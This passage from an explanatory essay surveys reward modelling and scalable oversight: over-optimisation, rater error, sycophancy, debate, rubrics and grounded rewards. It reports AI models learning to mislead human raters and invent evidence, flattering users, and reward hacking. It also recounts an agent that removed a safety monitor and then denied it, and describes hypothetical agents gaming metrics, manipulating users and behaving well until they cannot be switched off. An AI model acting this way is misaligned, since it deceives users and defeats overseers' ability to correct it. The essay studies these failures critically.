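K is the limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy, and M is the number of comparisons. The reasoning is that optimisation resembles picking the best from a set of answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. More comparisons let the developer search a larger set, with the same diminishing returns.

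Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The formula implies that 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. It fitted the results closely, while growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted badly. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The formula also implies that the drift limit should grow with log M. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, and a looser one risks over-optimisation. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, so this rule still needs testing in full reinforcement learning runs.

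### When the raters are wrong

In all these experiments, the gold model was right by definition. People make mistakes, and a reward model that predicted their judgements perfectly would reward those mistakes too.

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is a simple case. Raters couldn't tell how far the hand was from the ball, and more comparisons of the same kind would only have reinforced their error. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

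In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language models. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more if they judged correctly. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built from judgements of this task and one from general preferences about chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had tried only a few simple tests of their own.

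The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made the raters approve their work more often. "Wrong work accepted" in the table is the share of incorrect answers or programs that raters judged correct, before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
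| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

However, the set-up had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward models could mainly reward plausible arguments. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information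 is a realistic part of human evaluation, but their paper doesn't mention these limits.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, which used the general reward. They restored the text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the text again while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They didn't repeat the study with human raters.

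The human results still show that training against a judge who can't check the facts can produce a model that fools people more often, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and note that it has already appeared in products trained on user feedback.

### Thumbs up

One such product was ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

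OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal was useful, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

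Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although neither signal has changed. The designer of a driving reward has the same difficulty with weights, although people's reactions supply one of the terms in this example.

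The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision and added such tests to its release checks.

### Goblins

The effects of an error in a reward can also spread beyond the situations where developers apply it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Several months later, the company found that the main source was ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".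 On average, Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

During training, a reward meant to encourage this personality's playful style also favoured mentions of creatures. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, the reward tended to score those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI doesn't say whether a trained reward model produced these scores, but reward models are prone to this kind of failure.

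OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as mentions of the creatures increased under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples in later supervised training, which could reinforce the habit. In March 2026 it withdrew the nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins often, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

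Goblins are harmless and easy to count. If the reward had instead favoured a slightly overconfident tone, the same process could have spread that tone, and users would have been much less likely to notice.

### When raters disagree

Sometimes raters disagree only because they want different things. Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, and 40% firmly prefer the reverse. With the comparison formula that Christiano and colleagues used, the reward model fits these choices best when it scores the brief answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The difference in scores would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose the brief answer 60% of the time. The reward model can't distinguish these two cases unless it receives information about who is choosing.

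Optimisation then enlarges the majority's advantage. If the starting model gives brief and detailed answers equally often, training with β at 1 makes 60% of answers brief. With β at 0.1, the odds of a brief answer become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and 98% of answers are brief. The 40% who wanted detail almost never get it. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help them, because that only measures the 60–40 split more precisely.

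A single comparison also doesn't record how much the choice matters. If the brief answer gives each person in the majority 1 more point of satisfaction and each person in the minority 5 fewer, it lowers average satisfaction by 1.4 points but still gets the higher score.

Raters often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between them at 60% to 75%, though some of the disagreement comes from carelessness rather than differences in taste. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A model that knows a user's preferences could serve that user better, but it would presumably also give more flattery to users who prefer it.

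### Fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain should rise by:

b d log k

At d = 7.4 in the earlier example, a single round leaves no gain, while four rounds would give a gain of 5.1. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add.

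Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a "gold" reward model standing in for human judges. After one round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level when the policy drifted too far. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even when the policy drifted far. Most methods improved little after the third round, and none eliminated over-optimisation. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarting the policy from the original model. Policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover, so new comparisons are more useful if they are collected before over-optimisation sets in.

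### Several reward models and a shorter leash

Another remedy is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Suppose five of them give a good answer 3 points each. Four give a bad answer 2 points, and the fifth, which has a flaw, gives it 12. The bad answer averages 4 points, so it beats the good one. If the developer uses the lowest score instead, the good answer wins by 3 points to 2. The developer can also subtract a penalty when the reward models disagree.

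Coste and colleagues tested these rules with five reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. To imitate human error, they made 25% of the labels wrong. With best-of-n sampling, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation and raised the final gold score by up to about 75% compared with a single reward model. Simple averaging also improved the score but still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

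Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty for drifting, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Gao and colleagues had found that a drift penalty on its own worked much like stopping early, in that it kept the policy from going past the peak but did not raise it.

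Combining several reward models into an ensemble helps only where their errors differ. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got better results from reward models that were pretrained separately than from copies that differed only in the final stage of training. Even then, some reward hacking remained because all the models made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out but a shared bias stays.

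Newer designs are meant to make the reward model harder to exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes giving the reward model information from inside the policy and updating it as the policy changes. In a small illustration, eight over-optimised answers produced clearly different internal patterns from eight normal ones, which suggests that this information could help detect over-optimisation. Larger reward models also helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, particularly when the researchers combined several.

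None of these changes would have taught the simulated hand to grasp the ball. Five reward models trained on the same judgements would all have given the trick a high reward, and raters making fresh comparisons would have kept approving it because they were looking at the same misleading picture. The white lines worked because they let the raters see what the hand was doing.

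## Goals that people cannot easily judge

Raters misjudged the simulated hand because they couldn't see depth, and adding a few white lines corrected that. No comparable fix is obvious for a 300-page report, a 50,000-line program or a year-long plan. A person can read any of these in full and still not know whether it meets the goal. Leike and colleagues give several reasons. The material may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a company's computer network. Its effects may also come late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

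Comparisons lose much of their value when raters cannot easily judge what they are comparing. Suppose raters compare two reports on the safety of a bridge, and one has a serious calculation error on page 212. One rater in ten finds the error and prefers the sound report, and the rest choose at random. The sound report wins 55% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by only log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the faulty report reads better, and 60% of the raters who miss the error prefer it, the sound report wins only 46% of comparisons and the reward model gives the faulty one the higher score.

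### Training assistants to help with the judging

Leike and colleagues' answer is recursive reward modelling, in which people train agents on easier tasks and then use them to help judge a harder one. One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Rewarding it directly would be slow and expensive, because someone would have to read every novel to the end. Recursive reward modelling would go as follows:

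1. People train assistants to summarise a plot, check grammar, trace how a character develops or assess the flow of the prose. This is ordinary reward modelling, on jobs that most educated people could do themselves.
2. The novel-writing agent produces two novels. The assistants report on both, and a person uses the reports to pick the better one.
3. These choices train a reward model for novels, and reinforcement learning trains the writing agent to score highly on it.

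The steps can repeat, with each generation of agents helping people judge the next. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers assess only the people who report to them. The person at the top sees less and less of the detail and has to trust the levels below.

For this to work, each assistant's job has to be simpler than the one it helps to judge, and the jobs together have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether a plot is original, the writing agent can copy one without losing reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for gaps in the proposal.

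Errors may build up from one generation of assistants to the next. If each generation were 95% as reliable as the one before, the tenth would be only about 60% as reliable as the people who started the process. Assistants that look for each other's mistakes might prevent this.

An analogy with complexity theory shows what the assistants add. Someone who checks a single proposal x is testing whether it has some property φ(x). But a claim such as "this bridge design is safe" has a more complicated form:

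∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

A person judging whether a bridge design withstands every load can't test them all. An assistant can search for the load most likely to break the bridge, and the person then has to check only that one.

### Two models and a judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a model's opponent helps the judge evaluate its answer. Two equally capable models defend different answers to a question, and the judge, who knows less than either, decides which answer is right. That decision can serve as the reward. In the bridge example, the model arguing that the report is wrong would point to page 212, and the judge would have to check one calculation instead of 300 pages.

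The method relies on false claims being easier to expose than to defend. It can fail if a false argument is so long and tangled that the opponent can't refute it in terms the judge can follow. It can also fail if the judge has predictable biases that debaters can learn to exploit.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose which of two statements was true in questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. They answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single model, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

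| Set-up | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows show statistically significant changes. The third row is too uncertain to establish Carro and colleagues' claim that the benefit carries over to related subtopics. The debate group started about 10 points below the single-adviser group, which left it more room to improve, and finished about 9 points above it. Its final accuracy was still not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

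An earlier experiment found a smaller gain. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

The single adviser is a weak baseline, however, because if it has to defend the wrong answer half the time, people who simply believe it will be right half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made a fairer comparison, using AI judges. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its own solution. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions.

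| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
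| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The first figure depends on the wording of the prompt, and a simpler prompt halved it to 7.3 points. The two smallest changes could be due to chance.

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, given a claim that a program fails on an empty list, a good judge works through the program with that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to note the disagreement without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

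Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution reinforces it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A single critique did as well as a full debate with rebuttals, so developers could get most of the benefit without the rebuttals.

Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. Adding judges did not significantly help. When copies of the same model discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

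All these experiments used questions with known answers, since accuracy can't be measured without them. Debate is meant for questions where nobody has the answer, and the evidence for those is indirect. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of oversight in four games, in which debate succeeded more often than the other methods at a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised model, but every method did worse as the supervised model grew stronger. Some early evidence also comes from training. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 study found that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. In another, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank debate against recursive reward modelling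 for agents in real use.

### When help makes people trust too much

An assistant can also make a person's judgement worse. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people checking facts in AI-written text. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence led people to trust the assistant more appropriately. Choosing between the AI's rating and a person's based on the AI's confidence also worked better than using either alone.

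*READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that it is hard to help people who already have an answer from a system they know is usually right. A person who accepts every answer from an assistant that is right 95% of the time adds nothing in the other 5%, where the reward model most needs human judgement.

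### Goals in ordinary language

In debate, nobody has to write down what a good answer is, because the judge decides. Developers can instead describe the goal in ordinary language and have a model apply the description. Anthropic introduced an influential version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. A model answered prompts that invited harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote its answers using one of the principles. The researchers used supervised learning to train the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices instead of people's judgements about harm, but still used people's judgements about helpfulness.

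A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" covers cases that its writers never thought of, because the model already has some understanding of harm. But the model's understanding may differ from theirs, and they can find out only by checking its choices.

Applying a description of a goal case by case may work better than turning it into a formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better rewards from a language model's comparisons than from a reward function the model wrote, although their method also chose the features more carefully.

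Rubrics, which developers increasingly used as rewards in 2025 and 2026, make the description more specific. Once a model has checked an answer against each criterion, the reward can be a simple fraction:

score = points for the criteria met / total points available

A rubric for the bridge report might give 2 points for stating the expected load, 3 for giving a source for every figure, 3 for explaining the main uncertainty and 2 for being readable by a non-engineer. A report that meets all but the third criterion scores 7/10, or 0.7. Such scores give partial credit, and developers can see which criteria an agent fails. The scores also reduce the need for human comparisons, as DeepSeek found.

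The report with the error on page 212 could get full marks, because no criterion covers the calculations. Adding one would help only if the judge could check them. An agent could also earn the 3 points for sources by attaching references that don't support its figures, if the judge never opens them. Training can widen the gap between score and quality, as in the run on medical questions, where the rubric score kept rising after a separate measure of quality had begun to fall.

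Developers can test a rubric before they use it. When OpenAI built an evaluation of its own models, it wrote sample answers, had people label them acceptable or unacceptable, and checked whether a model applying the rubric graded them the same way. When a grade differed from the human label, reviewers worked out whether the rubric, the model or the label was wrong. This test finds grading mistakes on the sample answers, but an agent in training will produce answers unlike any of them.

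### OpenAI's move from rules to values

The answers in that evaluation had to comply with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Apart from an overview and some commentary, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consisted of direct instructions to the model, with a "chain of command" for settling conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

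The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps the chain of command and some firm limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this version drops most of the detailed style rules and adds guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what a person wants.

The Spec warns that a model that follows instructions too literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated. It also warns against the opposite mistake, in which the model privately decides what people "really" want and so takes the decision away from them. For instance, if a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

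Values like these solve part of the courier robot's problem. An instruction to act with care covers the vase, the wet floor and the sleeping dog without naming any of them, but it does not settle how many minutes' delay is acceptable to protect the vase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly argues that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. Mowshowitz considers the new document close to the old one in substance.

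Commentators also disagree about how far OpenAI has moved towards Anthropic's approach. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the change echoes Constitutional AI. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies have, if anything, moved further apart, because OpenAI's values are still principles for action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character.

Writing down values doesn't train a model to follow them. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, but it has not yet published the results. Constantin (2026) recalls in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

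### Rewards from measured consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who had both worked on the "reward is enough" proposal, want to rely less on human judgement. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object that raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate, so their understanding limits its performance. For example, experts scoring AlphaGo's moves one at a time might well have marked down Move 37, but a reward for winning the game could reinforce it.

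Silver and Sutton therefore propose "grounded" rewards, which come from measurable effects in the world. Exam results could provide the reward for an agent that teaches Spanish, and strength tests could provide it for an agent that designs materials. People can provide grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

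Users would still set the goal. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network would choose and combine suitable signals. In the simplest case, this is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent learns to increase this reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually change the weights. If the user is exhausted from walking all day, the weight on steps should fall. A small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning from measurements. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward in the same way before it did serious harm. They accept that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene.

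In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that such agents could become very powerful, but argues that the plan does not make them safe. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint-shaking machine, or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or threaten the user into saying they are satisfied. If every available combination of signals is dangerous to maximise, a better method for choosing between them does not solve the problem.

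Silver and Sutton would reply that people can notice the problem and change the reward. Byrnes accepts that this works today and will keep working for some time, but it stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce this danger but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

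Silver and Sutton are right that human judgement limits what an agent can learn, but the limit is less strict than they suggest. Raters taught Hopper, a simulated robot, to do a backflip that none of them could have demonstrated, because they only had to recognise one. The experiments with debate and critics suggest that judges can recognise more with help, at least on questions with known answers.

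Byrnes has the better argument about the reward itself. Exam results and step counts are proxies, and they remain incomplete even when measured accurately. Changing the weights as problems appear is essentially the remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. It requires, among other things, that the agent doesn't interfere with the changes, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect a very capable agent to meet that condition.

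Byrnes's prediction that such agents would be callous and deceptive by default is less certain, because it depends on what goal they learn, and the experiments on goal misgeneralisation show how hard that is to foresee. But this uncertainty does not solve the problem, and Byrnes notes that misgeneralisation could itself lead an agent to protect its goals from correction.

Measured consequences also arrive too late for some of the tasks people find hardest to judge. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had to wait for a year-long plan to finish, its training would take 10,400 years. Silver and Sutton think the slowness of real-world trials could slow AI progress. Developers who don't want to wait would have to reward early signs of success, such as the state of the project after a month, and someone would have to judge which signs to trust.
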